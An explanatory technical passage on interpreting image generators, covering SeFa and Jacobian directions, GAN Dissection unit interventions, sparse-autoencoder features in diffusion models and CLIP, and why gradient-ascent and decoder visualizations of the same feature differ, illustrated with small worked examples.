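### What the weights alone reveal

*Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs* (Shen and Zhou, 2020) introduces SeFa, a method that finds directions without generating any samples. It uses only the generator's first step, which in most GANs has the form *y = Az + b*. Moving *z* by *αv* changes *y* by *αAv*, whatever *z* is. SeFa selects the unit vectors *v* that make *Av* longest, which are the eigenvectors of *AᵀA* with the largest eigenvalues.

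Suppose the latent space has two dimensions and

A = diag(3, 1),

which multiplies the first value by 3 and leaves the second alone. A step of length 1 along the first axis moves the next layer by 3, and the same step along the second axis moves it by 1. *AᵀA* is diag(9, 1), so SeFa ranks the first axis highest. The calculation would be the same whether the first axis turned a head, changed the lighting or did three unrelated things together. It measures the size of an effect, not its meaning.

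*OptGAN* (2022) describes SeFa as roughly PCA on the weights, and GANSpace as PCA on latent vectors. When participants compared the two methods on StyleGAN faces, they judged that SeFa changed the intended attribute more adequately in 59% of cases and GANSpace in 41%.

A direction that has a large effect in the first step doesn't always change the image visibly. For five generators, Shen and Zhou asked ten annotators about the top 50 directions for the earliest layers. The annotators counted only 9 to 15 that obviously changed the content, and about as many that were meaningful.

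Labels offer a more direct way to find a direction that controls a particular property. InterFaceGAN, an earlier method, generates many images, labels them with an attribute predictor, and fits a linear classifier to their latent vectors. Moving a latent vector across the classifier's boundary should then add or remove the attribute. The method requires a predictor for every attribute, and it can't reveal a property that nobody thought to label.

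Shen and Zhou compared the two methods on faces from a Progressive GAN, an older generator. They moved 2,000 images along each direction and used a separate predictor to measure how the scores for several attributes changed. These are the results for the direction meant to add glasses:

| Method | Pose | Gender | Age | Glasses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InterFaceGAN (labels) | −0.01 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
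| SeFa (weights) | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.09 |

SeFa's scores for the glasses direction are identical to those for its gender direction, so it evidently found no separate direction for glasses. Shen and Zhou explain that glasses are not a large variation and so don't meet SeFa's objective. But even the direction fitted to labels changed gender more than glasses. The labels mark which faces have glasses, but don't specify which of the accompanying differences the classifier should ignore.

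Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are another source of directions. The decoder of an SAE trained on a generator's activations contains thousands of them, each with examples of when it is active. Researchers have used these directions mostly on diffusion models.

### The Jacobian, and why equal steps give unequal changes

SeFa's matrix describes only the first step, and later layers can reverse its ranking. If the rest of the generator multiplied the first value by 0.1 and left the second alone, the two steps in the example would move the image by 0.3 and 1. The matrix for the whole generator is the Jacobian *J*, which has a row for each pixel value and a column for each latent dimension. Each entry is the rate at which that pixel changes with that dimension. For a small step *δ*, as *Geodesic Clustering in Deep Generative Models* (2018) derives from Taylor's theorem,

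‖G(z + δ) − G(z)‖² ≈ δᵀ JᵀJ δ

*JᵀJ* therefore converts small latent steps into distances between images. If *J* is diag(3, 1), a step of (0.1, 0) gives a squared distance of 9 × 0.01 = 0.09, so the image moves by 0.3. A step of (0, 0.1) moves it by 0.1.

The eigenvectors of *JᵀJ* with the largest eigenvalues are the directions in which the image changes fastest. *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications* (2021) found that these directions often correspond to changes a person can name, and that SeFa's directions largely agree with them. In trained GANs, then, how fast the image changes along a direction is a useful clue to whether a person can interpret the change, although the mathematics does not guarantee this.

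In a real generator, *J* also changes from place to place. For example, a generator with one latent value and one pixel might compute *G(z) = z²*. Moving *z* from 0 to 2 in four equal steps then gives pixel values of 0, 0.25, 1, 2.25 and 4. The first step changes the image by 0.25 and the last by 1.75. The direction and step size stay the same throughout, but a viewer might think that something special happens near the end. Measuring the distances between successive images and spacing the steps to make those distances equal would fix this.

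Besides changing the image unevenly, a straight latent line can change it more than necessary. The length of a path is the sum of the lengths that *JᵀJ* assigns to its small steps. If a region where *J* is large lies between two points, going around it can produce less total change in the image, much as walking around a hill can be shorter than climbing over it. *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (2019), which introduced StyleGAN2, points out that the line between two similar images may pass through very different ones. Straight lines would be the shortest paths if the generator preserved all distances, and StyleGAN2's training encourages it to come closer to doing so. *Curveball Steering* (2026) instead looks for a better path by placing a row of points between two fixed ends and adjusting them.

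It is unclear how much this matters in practice. *The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models* (2017) found surprisingly little curvature in VAEs trained on faces and house numbers, so straight lines in their latent spaces were close to the shortest paths. The paper tested only VAEs on those two datasets, and notes that other models may be more curved.

These distances also depend on how one compares images. Shifting a striped shirt by half a stripe changes nearly all its pixels and adding thin glasses changes few, but a person would probably consider the glasses more important. *On Linear Interpolation in the Latent Space of Deep Generative Models* (2021) calls it an open question whether distances between images are meaningful for this purpose. One can measure distances in a classifier's features instead, but *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) warns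 that an ordinary classifier's vulnerability to adversarial examples distorts these distances.

### Switching units off and on

A traversal in the latent space changes the whole image. To find which parts of a generator draw a particular object, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, examined single channels, which they call units, in Progressive GANs trained on scenes such as churches and kitchens. They first compared each unit's activity with the objects in the generated images. A separate segmentation network marked which pixels belonged to each object. They enlarged the unit's grid to the size of the image, applied a threshold to get a mask, and calculated

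IoU = pixels in both masks / pixels in either mask

If a unit is active on 60 pixels, a table covers 80, and 40 belong to both, the intersection over union (IoU) is 40/100 = 0.4. One unit in a dining-room generator matched tables of many shapes and materials with an IoU of 0.34. In the first convolutional layer, almost no units matched objects. Many did in layers 4 to 7, and from layer 10 onwards units mostly matched materials, edges and colours.

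Bau and colleagues also asked people to name the 512 units of one layer from the images that activate each unit most. For 201 units, at least half of the people's labels matched. The automatic method gave 154 of these a confident label, and most raters accepted its label for 149 of them. In one disagreement, people called a unit "sofa" after seeing its top 20 images, but the automatic method chose "ceiling" because it also counted weaker responses in a sample of 1,000 images.

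A match doesn't show that the unit causes the object, so Bau and colleagues switched units off by setting them to zero, and on by setting them to a constant typical of the object. They defined the effect of a set of units as the amount of the object in the image with the units on, minus the amount with them off. Objects tended to depend on several units, so the team used an optimiser to find sets with a large effect.

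Some units produced visible faults in the images. It took a person about ten minutes to find 20 of these among 512.

| Change to the generator | FID (lower is better) | People preferring the changed image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 43.16 | – |
| 20 faulty units off | 27.14 | 72.4% |
| 20 random units off | 43.17 | 49.9% |

The random units are a good control because they show that switching off 20 units chosen at random isn't enough. But Bau and colleagues calculated these scores on images that strongly activate the faulty units, so the average image would improve less.

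In conference rooms, switching off 20 units for people, curtains or windows removed most of the pixels showing them. Doing the same for tables and chairs made them smaller or sparser but rarely removed them. Bau and colleagues suggest that the generator has learned no alternative, because a conference room without chairs is hardly a conference room. Windows were similarly hard to remove from bedrooms.

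The effect of switching units on also depended on the surroundings. Switching on twenty "door" units added doors to buildings, in a size and style that suited each one, but had no such effect in the sky or on trees. Later layers must therefore be able to suppress a door that an earlier layer has started. So units may be related to an object even if an intervention on them fails, and an intervention that works in one context may not work in others.

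### Drawing one activation vector from a hidden layer

Herdt and Maass (2024), in *Visualize and Paint GAN Activations*, work with whole activation vectors instead of selected channels. Much as in feature inversion, they ask which picture corresponds to a given vector. Because a generator outputs pictures, they don't need to search for an input, as they would with a classifier. They copy the vector to every position of the hidden layer and run the remaining layers once. They take the vectors from the generator's own activations, because a random vector would probably be unlike any the later layers normally receive.

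This works well for textures. A vector from an animal's fur, for example, fills the picture with fur. But a vector from an eye can produce one long, stretched eye with fur below it, because the later layers need some contrast between positions. For such vectors, Herdt and Maass place copies in blocks of 2×2 or 3×3 positions and leave the original activations in between, which produces a grid of separate eyes.

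To sort the vectors, they made both pictures for 2,048 of them and compared each pair using a ResNet50's activations, only at positions where both pictures contained the copied vector. They call a vector tileable if its two pictures are similar. The stretched eye is a reason for caution about the method in general, because no ordinary image has the same activation vector at every position.

Herdt and Maass used the same technique to paint a chosen type of tissue into part of a synthetic pathology image, by replacing the vectors in part of a hidden layer. This could be useful for making labelled training data. They say that using all channels lets them paint a structure into any context, whereas *GAN Dissection* could add doors only in some contexts. They show this only through examples, mainly with a GAN of their own that has no further inputs after the painted layer. StyleGAN2 has such inputs,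 and they acknowledge that these affect what the painted vector produces. They also combined two tissue stains in one image, which the fully trained GAN didn't do in normal use. An intervention can therefore produce images that the generator would rarely make by itself.

### The bottleneck and other layers of diffusion models

A diffusion model runs the same network many times, so there are more places to intervene. In many models this network is a U-Net, which shrinks the grid of activations in several stages and then enlarges it. Researchers call the space of activations at the narrowest point, the bottleneck, h-space. Traversals work here too, if the starting noise stays fixed and the change applies at the chosen denoising steps. *One-Step is Enough* by Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) reports that Kwon and colleagues showed that diffusion models have a semantically meaningful latent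 space, and that Park and colleagues analysed that space with the same kind of geometry as *JᵀJ*.

In *Revelio*, Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on several layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5. On photographs of pets, features at the bottleneck responded to animals in similar positions, while features in a later layer separated the breeds. On Caltech-101, a dataset of more varied objects such as ships and elephants, the bottleneck separated the classes better. Kim and colleagues suspect this is because shape is enough to tell those classes apart. The layer that best separates the classes therefore depends partly on the photographs. These results show what activates the features, but not how changing them affects an image.

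Surkov and colleagues tested such changes in SDXL Turbo, a model that can generate an image in one to four steps. Its U-Net has 11 transformer blocks, each of which adds an update to the activations it receives. The researchers trained a separate SAE on the updates from each of the four blocks that most influenced the image. Each SAE was trained on 384 million vectors, and the best ones had 5,120 features, of which up to 160 could be active at a position. To switch a feature on, the researchers added its decoder direction to the update in a chosen area. The training data came only from one-step generation, but the SAEs also worked with four steps and on the original SDXL model, which uses many more steps.

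To test edits systematically, Surkov and colleagues generated pairs of images from the same noise and nearly the same prompt, such as "a cute little pig with big eyes" and "a cute little bunny with big eyes". They then subtracted some of the features active in one animal and added some from the other. A good edit should match the new prompt according to CLIP without changing the rest of the image much. SAE features did better than single neurons in eight of nine types of edit, with 20 to 47 examples of each. The exception was deleting an object, where the edit sometimes moved the object instead. A simple baseline that transfers the whole update, with no SAE, was also highly effective. The main advantage of the SAE is that it lets a person inspect the pieces and choose how much to transfer.

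From their experiments, Surkov and colleagues propose a division of labour between the blocks:

| Block | Proposed role | How often the test selected its features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| down.2.1 | Composition | Rarely |
| mid.0 (bottleneck) | More abstract information | Rarely |
| up.0.0 | Local details | Most for changing, adding or deleting objects, and for content and pose |
| up.0.1 | Colour, texture and style | Most for colour, material, background and style |

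The counts support the roles of the last two blocks but not the first. The researchers were surprised that the test rarely selected features in down.2.1, because those features had strong effects when switched on by hand. This may be because the test ranks features by how much their activations differ between the two images, and images generated from the same noise and similar prompts often have much the same composition. A low count is therefore weak evidence that a block has little effect. Surkov and colleagues call their account a preliminary hypothesis and are least certain about mid.0.

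### Finding a feature by what activates it, then steering with it

A feature's top images show what activates it, while its decoder direction determines what it adds to the network. *D-Scope*, by Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), studies diffusion transformers, which have no U-Net. For each SAE feature, it collects the 64 image patches that activate the feature most, each from a different image, and averages their SigLIP 2 embeddings. It uses this average only to find the feature and the decoder direction only to change the image.

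Suppose a user wants to turn a dress red. Matching the text "red dress" to the averages may find a feature for dresses in general, so *D-Scope* can first subtract the embedding of "dress" from that of "red dress", which leaves mostly the redness. It then adds the chosen feature's direction to the activations in the dress's region of the image at every denoising step, keeping the prompt and starting noise unchanged.

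Xu and colleagues trained 150 SAEs on two generators and found that accurate reconstruction is a poor guide to how many features are usable. One SAE explained 99.97% of the variance in its input, but only 1.5% of its features had been active recently in training, and only 0.5% of the sampled features had enough patches to be searchable.

Xu and colleagues then tested 1,000 edits, covering 100 target concepts in ten contexts each. As a reference, they generated a second image from a prompt describing the finished edit and steered with the difference between the two images' activations. With the best SAE for each of three generators, a single feature achieved 78% to 86% of the reference's average gain. They used SigLIP 2 both to choose the features and to score the results, which may favour the method. They also picked the best strength separately for each edit, so a user who had to choose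 a strength in advance would gain less.

Finding a more relevant feature did not reliably make the edit more precise. Subtracting the general term improved the average score inside the target area for all 15 SAEs tested on each generator. On Nitro-1-PixArt, it also reduced unwanted change elsewhere for 14 of the 15, but on SANA it increased unwanted change for all 15. In one example, doubling the strength of the edit brought no further gain in the target area but nearly doubled the change outside it. Researchers can't predict these side effects from the patches that activate a feature, so they have to measure them on the generated images.

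## Why gradient ascent and decoding draw the same feature differently

Gradient ascent produces an input that makes a feature fire strongly. A fixed-decoder view shows how raising the feature changes the output. Both pictures can be accurate and still look different, because the best pattern for detecting something is usually not the pattern that thing adds to an image. This happens even in a two-pixel model, where we can calculate both exactly.

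### Reading a signal and writing it

The distinction between reading and writing vectors comes from research on brain recordings. Researchers often train a linear classifier to recognise a mental state, then treat its weights as a map of where that state appears in the brain. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) showed that this map can be badly wrong. The weights form a reading vector, which extracts the signal from the data, and it can point in a different direction from the writing vector, which describes how the signal appears in the data.

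In their simplest example, one channel records a signal plus interference from the heartbeat, and a second channel records only the interference. The same calculation works for two pixels. Let a street lamp light the first pixel, and let daylight light both:

x₁ = s + n

x₂ = n

Here *s* is the brightness of the lamp and *n* is the daylight. Both are differences from their averages, vary independently and have a variance of 1. Subtracting the second pixel from the first leaves *s*, so the reading vector is *w* = (1, −1). Turning up the lamp by 1 brightens only the first pixel, so the writing vector is *a* = (1, 0).

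Gradient ascent on *w · x*, with an equal penalty on both pixels, draws a bright pixel next to a dark one, while decoding draws only the bright pixel. The dark pixel helps the detector because it is evidence that the bright pixel's light doesn't come from daylight. But lamps don't darken their surroundings, so the ascent picture is misleading about what a lamp does.

The detector's activation is 1 for the image (1, 0) and 0 for the image (1, 1), but the decoded picture doesn't show that the second pixel matters. A person who took the picture as a description of the detector might therefore expect both images to activate it equally.

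The reading vector also depends on the interference, as these variations show:

| Light on the second pixel | Writing vector of the lamp | Reading vector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Daylight | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Daylight at half strength | (1, 0) | (1, −2) |
| Daylight, and the lamp at half strength | (1, 0.5) | (2, −2) |

In the second row, the lamp has the same effect as before, but the ascent picture changes. In the third, the lamp has a different effect, but the reading vector still points in its original direction, so ascent draws the same pattern with more contrast. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) makes the same point about linear models in general, where the interference largely determines the direction of the weights.

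Haufe and colleagues measured the size of the problem in simulated 64-channel recordings, where they knew the true writing vector. They mixed a weak signal with stronger interference and noise, and trained three kinds of linear classifier on 100 such datasets. The classifiers' weights correlated with the true writing vector at only 0.44 to 0.76, and all three kinds put large weights on a group of channels that didn't contain the signal. Converting the same weights into estimates of the writing vector raised the correlations to between 0.96 and 0.99.

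Deep networks seem to have a lot of interference to cancel. Kindermans and colleagues tested this on VGG-16, an image classifier with 16 layers. They estimated which part of each neuron's input carried the signal, removed that part, and measured how well a linear model could predict the neuron's output from the rest. Removing the part along the neuron's weights worked to some extent in the first layer. In higher layers, it was hardly better than using a random direction, whereas writing vectors estimated from data worked much better. The test concerns each neuron's weights on the layer below, so it doesn't directly measure how misleading a complete synthesised image is.

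### How a prior can turn one picture into the other

The ascent picture of the lamp contains a dark pixel because the penalty treats all images of the same total brightness as equally plausible. A better penalty would use the covariance matrix *C*, which describes how pixels vary together in real images. In the lamp example, the rows of *C* are (2, 1) and (1, 1), because the first pixel has variance 2, the second has variance 1, and their covariance is 1.

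A penalty built from this matrix changes the objective to

w · x − ½ xᵀC⁻¹x

At the maximum, the gradient *w − C⁻¹x* is zero, so

x = Cw = (2 × 1 − 1 × 1, 1 × 1 − 1 × 1) = (1, 0)

This is the writing vector. With the right prior, gradient ascent draws the same picture as decoding.

The penalty is ½(*s*² + *n*²), where *s* is the level of the lamp and *n* is the level of the daylight. The original ascent image, (1, −1), requires a lamp at 2 and daylight at −1, which gives a penalty of 2.5. The image (1, 0) requires only a lamp at 1 and has a penalty of 0.5. Since the detector responds only to *s*, moving the daylight away from 0 increases the penalty without raising the activation.

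Haufe and colleagues use the same formula to convert a reading vector into a writing vector, but also divide by the variance of the extracted signal, which is 1 here. If the images are normally distributed, the result is also the most probable image under the tilted distribution with *b* = 1.

Weaker priors don't have this effect:

| Penalty | Image that ascent draws |
| --- | --- |
| Equal penalty on both pixels | (1, −1) |
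| Equal penalty, plus ½(x₁ − x₂)² for differences between neighbours | (0.33, −0.33) |
| Penalty based on each pixel's variance but not their covariance | (2, −1) |
| Penalty based on the full covariance matrix | (1, 0) |

The detector relies on a difference between neighbouring pixels. The smoothness penalty discourages such differences, so it only makes the whole pattern fainter and doesn't correct it. Pixel regularisers can therefore make a synthesised image smoother without bringing it closer to what the feature adds to an image.

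Whitening in activation atlases does the reverse, multiplying a cell's average activation vector by *C⁻¹*. In this example, *C⁻¹a* is (1, −1), the reading vector. Whitening turns an average, which describes what a group of activation vectors looks like, into a target that is closer to a detector for that group.

Even a perfect prior doesn't always recover the effect of raising a feature. If people switch on lamps when it gets dark, *s* and *n* might have a covariance of −0.5. The rows of *C* are then (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), and *Cw* is (0.5, −0.5). Ascent now draws a dark second pixel because darkness accompanies lamps in the data, but turning up one lamp would still add only (1, 0). The prior captures what tends to occur with the feature, which matches the feature's effect only if the other causes vary independently of it. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that their converted vectors can't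 separate correlated brain processes either.

The calculation is also exact only for a linear detector, and a covariance matrix captures only part of how real photographs vary.

### Encoder and decoder directions in a sparse autoencoder

For every feature, an SAE has a reading vector in its encoder and a writing vector in its decoder. The lamp example is in effect a tiny SAE with two decoder directions, (1, 0) for the lamp and (1, 1) for daylight. To recover the two brightnesses, the encoder needs the reading vectors (1, −1) for the lamp and (0, 1) for daylight. Neither matches its decoder direction, because the decoder directions overlap and the encoder has to cancel the overlap.

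*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives this explanation for a real SAE, in which the average cosine similarity between a feature's encoder and decoder vectors was 0.57. In the lamp example, the similarity is 0.71 for both features. The paper also found that features whose decoder vectors overlapped least with others tended to have the most similar encoder and decoder vectors.

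The gap between a feature's encoder and decoder vectors varies between models and layers. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, report average cosines between the two of about 0.8 for SAEs trained on the language model Gemma-2-9B, falling to about 0.55 in early layers, and much lower values for Llama-3.1-8B. They therefore treat a feature as a pair of vectors. They also note that setting a feature to zero removes only what its decoder vector added, so doing so can't confirm a claim about what makes the feature fire.

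*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes an extreme case in which an SAE can learn the right decoder direction for a feature while the matching encoder entry almost never scores high enough against the others to become active. Someone could still decode that direction into an image, but the image alone wouldn't show that the feature almost never fires.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured how often SAE features in two Gemma 2 language models fire on the same words they promote. They sampled 100 features from each layer and listed the words that each feature's decoder direction promotes most. A feature has a high input score if it also fires on those words, and a high output score if raising its activation makes the model more likely to produce them. Few features scored highly on both. High input scores occurred mainly in the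 first half of the layers, and high output scores mainly in the last third.

One early feature fired on the word "primary". Raising it moderately had no useful effect, and raising it further made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". A later feature had an input score of 0, yet raising it produced fluent sentences about hair. When Arad and colleagues steered only with features that had high output scores, their benchmark result rose from 0.29 to 0.55 at one layer and from 0.39 to 0.47 at another.

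The separation between what activates a feature and its effect on the output is probably sharper in language models than in image models. A language model predicts the next word, so a feature that fires on "New" and promotes "York" would have a low input score even if it worked perfectly. An image generator has no equivalent built-in shift. The experiment shows that a feature's effect can differ from what activates it, but not how often this happens in images.

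In a deep network, the two pictures also depend on different parts of the computation. Gradient ascent traces the encoder direction back to the input through the layers before the SAE, while decoding passes the decoder direction forward through the layers after it, or through a separately trained decoder. The pictures could therefore differ even if the two directions were identical.

### Both methods on the same features of Stable Diffusion

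Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) used both methods on the same features of an image generator in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*. They applied latent visualization by optimization (LVO), their version of gradient ascent for diffusion models, to a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on pictures in many artistic styles. They studied one layer in the half of the U-Net that enlarges the grid, and compared its raw channels with the features of an SAE that other researchers had trained on that layer.

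LVO has four steps:

1. Run the model on its training images and find up to three denoising steps at which the feature is most often among the 20 most active.
2. Steer with the feature by adding its decoder direction to the layer's activations, and generate an image. For a raw channel, raise that channel instead.
3. Starting from this steered image, use gradient ascent to raise the feature's activation at one of the chosen denoising steps. The search changes the image's representation in the model's latent space and leaves all weights fixed.
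4. Decode the result into pixels.

The search takes 100 steps, which is about a minute per feature on an A100, a data-centre graphics card. Searching over pixels would be roughly ten times slower because the gradient would also have to pass through the model's autoencoder.

Szokalski and Modrzejewski chose the settings by eye, using the first 30 channels and the first 30 SAE features. They then presented two channels and two SAE features in detail. One of the channels and both SAE features come from outside the first 30, so these are selected examples and can't show how often the method works.

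| Unit | Ascent picture | Highest activation reached | Activation in normal use | Steered picture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAE feature 9984 | Colourful diagonal strokes | 10.6 | Up to 3–4 | Mostly grey-beige |
| SAE feature 10331 | A human figure | 6.7 | – | Mostly plain grey-blue |
| Channel 25 | Fur, eyes, noses and feathers | 14.3 | 3–5 | No recognisable structure |
| Channel 1214 | Butterfly shapes or noise | 11.7 | 2.5–3.5 | A generic focal point |

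Feature 9984 produced strokes running from top left to bottom right at every chosen denoising step and with different random seeds. The training images that activated it most shared this diagonal arrangement but no object or texture, so a person looking only at those images could easily miss the arrangement. Feature 10331 produced a human figure at two of its three chosen steps, and the training images that activated it most also contained people. At the third step, its activation reached only 1.8 and the picture still looked like the steered image the search had started from.

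A high activation doesn't explain why the SAE pictures were clearer, because the raw channels also reached at least about three times their normal activation and their pictures were confusing. The agreement with training images is better evidence for the diagonal interpretation than the value of 10.6.

The steered pictures were uninformative for all four units, but this is weak evidence against decoding in general. Szokalski and Modrzejewski chose the steering strength to provide good starting images for ascent, not to make the steered pictures as clear as possible. For SAE features they used 500 times the feature's maximum activation. When they doubled this for feature 27, steering alone produced a clear image of flowers. For feature 9984, their main text mentions a uniform pattern of strokes in the steered images, but their appendix describes generic images with no consistent diagonal structure.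 Steering did produce recognisable edits in other generators, both in experiments by Surkov and colleagues and in *D-Scope*.

The two methods are not independent in this experiment either, because the decoder direction helps determine the ascent picture even though the search maximises the encoder's output. When the search started from random noise, it produced only noise for all the channels and SAE features in that test. When it started from a steered image, it produced coherent pictures. To find out how much of the picture comes from the starting image, one could start the search for feature 9984 from images steered with unrelated features and check whether the diagonals still appear.

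The need for a good starting image is consistent with the lamp example. For SAE features, LVO penalises extreme latent values and keeps their overall mean and variance close to normal. These penalties contain almost no information about which values tend to occur together, so much of the prior has to come from the starting image.

The optimisation settings also affect the picture. For SAE feature 14, weak regularisation produced a muddy texture that looked like a crowd. With larger random shifts, rotations and changes of scale, the picture showed cables instead, which also appeared in the feature's training images. Szokalski and Modrzejewski suggest that the search had escaped from a poor local maximum. This is plausible, but if researchers prefer settings whose pictures resemble the training images, the resemblance becomes weaker evidence that the pictures are right.

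They judged all the results by eye, explaining that there is no accepted measure of how interpretable a picture is to people. Prediction tests like those used for image classifiers could still help. For example, participants could see either the ascent picture or the steered picture for feature 9984, then choose which of two new images activates the feature more.

### The two methods side by side

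| | Gradient ascent | Fixed-decoder view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question | Which input makes the feature fire? | How does the output change when the feature rises? |
| SAE vector | Encoder | Decoder |
| Inputs | A feature, a starting image or noise, and usually a prior | A starting vector, a direction and the size of the change |
| Frozen parts | The network under study, and the SAE or generator if there is one | The decoder, or the whole generator |
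| What changes | The image or its latent representation, over many steps | An internal vector, once or at several denoising steps |
| Randomness | Starting noise and random transformations | None in a deterministic decoder with a fixed input; starting noise in a diffusion model |
| Cost | Often seconds to minutes per picture | One pass, or one denoising run, per picture; sometimes a decoder to train first |
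| Typical failure | Noise, or patterns that help detection but aren't part of what the feature produces | No clear change, or details that come from the decoder or the starting vector |

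## Maps of features drawn by a decoder

A decoder can also draw the icons for a whole map of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. Researchers steer the same starting vector with each feature in turn, and the decoder draws each result. A layout algorithm then places similar features near each other. An activation atlas shows combinations of activations that photographs produce, while this map shows the separate directions from which the SAE builds such combinations, with icons that show how each direction changes the output.

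### The CLIP feature library

Daujotas (2024), in *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images*, made a map of this kind for CLIP:

1. Pass 1.4 million ImageNet images through a CLIP image encoder, which turns each one into an embedding of 1,280 values.
2. Train an SAE with 163,840 features on these embeddings, 128 times as many features as values.
3. Take the embedding of one standard image, the template, and set a single feature to 7.5 times its maximum activation.
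4. Give the changed embedding to Kandinsky 2.2, an open-source diffusion model that, like unCLIP's decoder, can draw an image from a CLIP embedding.
5. Repeat this for other features, and arrange the top 1,000 in two dimensions.

Daujotas calls each picture a feature expression icon. Examples include icons for being held, for the American robin, and for three of something. The template helps most with features like the last one. Photographs of three things may have nothing else in common, but a viewer can compare the icon with the template to see what the feature changed.

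About 58,000 of the features, or 35%, were "alive": at least one image in the dataset activated them. An online library covers more than 50,000 features, but the map shows fewer than 2% of the live ones. Many of the most active features responded to image borders, compression artefacts or slight differences in light. Features for dogs, objects, scenes and styles ranked lower.

### Adding back the reconstruction error

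The SAE explained 88% of the variance in the embeddings, and images drawn from its reconstructions lost some aesthetic quality. Daujotas therefore calculated what each reconstruction had missed and added it back after the edit.

Let *h* be the original embedding and *r* the SAE's reconstruction of it, so the error is *h − r*. Raising feature *k* by an amount *Δ* changes the reconstruction to *r + Δdₖ*, where *dₖ* is the feature's dictionary direction. Adding back the error gives

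(r + Δdₖ) + (h − r) = h + Δdₖ

The reconstruction cancels out when the error is added back. Suppose the original embedding *h* is (4, 3), and the SAE reconstructs it as (3, 2.5) using 3 units of the direction (1, 0) and 2.5 units of (0, 1). The error is (1, 0.5). Setting the first feature to 10 changes the reconstruction to (10, 2.5), and adding the error gives (11, 3). This is *h* plus 7 units of (1, 0), where 7 is the feature's new activation minus its old one.

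The icon therefore shows one direction as drawn by a fixed decoder. A poor reconstruction of the template can't spoil the icon, so a clear icon isn't evidence that the SAE reconstructs embeddings well. The SAE's encoder affects the icon only through the size of *Δ*.

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, use the same algebra with a decoder for two newer vision encoders, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. They multiply a feature's activation *cₖ* by a factor *γ* instead of setting it to a fixed value, so the edited vector is

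h + (γ − 1)cₖdₖ

Setting *γ* to 1 leaves the original vector unchanged. If the feature is inactive, *cₖ* is zero and *γ* has no effect. Multiplication therefore works only on images that already activate the feature, while setting *cₖ* to a fixed value can also add a feature that the template lacks.

### How clear the icons and labels were

A human reviewer judged that 88% of 200 randomly sampled icons clearly showed the intended change. Given the sample size, the true share could plausibly be between about 83% and 92%. Daujotas also had Gemini, Google's AI model, label each feature using the template, the icon and the images that activated the feature most. The reviewer rated 63% of 200 randomly sampled labels as good or great.

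The two scores are not independent, because Gemini saw the icons. Daujotas reports that icons helped with ambiguous features, but does not compare the labels with ones written without icons. One reader of the post found that Gemini had given the label "Harmful stereotypes" to a feature that seemed to represent casual photographs of trans women in nice dresses.

This is early evidence from a post on LessWrong, an online forum, and the ratings apparently came from the project's own team. There was no control with random directions or mismatched labels, so it's unclear how often the reviewer would have found a convincing match by chance.

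Some features barely changed the template, even at 7.5 times their maximum activation. They represented things like text or fine compression artefacts, and Daujotas found that intervening on them was generally not meaningful. Since compression artefacts were common among the most active features, the map of the top 1,000 may contain many features that this method draws badly.

An icon may stay unchanged only because Kandinsky can't draw the property or doesn't use that part of the embedding. CLIP does respond to text, as the apple labelled "iPod" showed. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports that suppressing selected features defends the encoder against attacks that use misleading writing in an image.

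### The follow-up on LAION images

In August 2024, Daujotas published a follow-up, *Case study interpreting manipulating and controlling CLIP*. The new SAE was trained on 5 million images from LAION-2B, a more varied collection than ImageNet. It had half as many features (81,920), but slightly more of them were alive (60,620). About 60 features were active for an average image. The SAE explained only 65% of the variance, probably because the images were harder to compress.

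The first post omitted the number of features active at once, and readers asked for it. Explained variance means little without this number, because an SAE with no limit on active features can reconstruct almost anything.

Daujotas chose among several trained SAEs by looking at samples of their icons. This is a reasonable way to choose a tool for editing images, but it means the icons are clear partly because of how the SAE was chosen.

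Several active features often represented much the same thing, such as a cat, so the follow-up also groups them. For each image, it clusters the directions of the active features with k-means, giving more weight to features with higher activations. It uses the largest number of clusters for which every cluster has at least a minimum share of the total activation. Suppose the clusters for a cat, a pattern and some fog have activations of 14, 4 and 2. If the minimum is 3, the fog is too weak to have its own cluster, so the method tries fewer clusters.

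Daujotas uses activation as a rough measure of importance because lowering a fog feature thinned the fog, and lowering an animal's features shrank the animal until it disappeared. The decoder can then draw one icon for a whole group. The groups apply only to the image they came from. He also mostly examined images that seemed interesting, which he acknowledges could miss unexpected behaviour.

### Comparison with the 2019 atlas

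| | Activation atlas, 2019 | CLIP feature map, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What a point is | An activation vector from a photograph; each icon stands for the average of a cell | One SAE feature |
| How it is placed | UMAP on the activation vectors, or t-SNE for a single class | A two-dimensional layout whose method the post doesn't name |
| How the icon is made | Gradient ascent towards the average vector | A decoder draws the template after one feature has been raised |
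| What a crowded area means | Photographs often produce such vectors, though the layout distorts density | The dictionary has many similar features, however rarely they are active |
| What neighbours share | Similar combinations of activations | Similar directions or similar activity, depending on the layout |
| What is missing | The parts that make up each combination | How the parts combine |

Drawing one feature at a time avoids the problem of averages that match none of their inputs. But the density of the map is harder to interpret, because a feature counts once whether it is active for ten photographs or ten thousand. A crowded region of dogs might mean the SAE has split dogs into many narrow features, and a larger dictionary could make it more crowded.

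UMAP also tends to show data as roughly equally dense even when they are not, as *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) notes. According to McInnes and colleagues, it is less prone to finding structure in noise when it has more data. The atlas had up to a million points and this map had a thousand, so small groups on the map are less trustworthy if its layout used UMAP or something similar.

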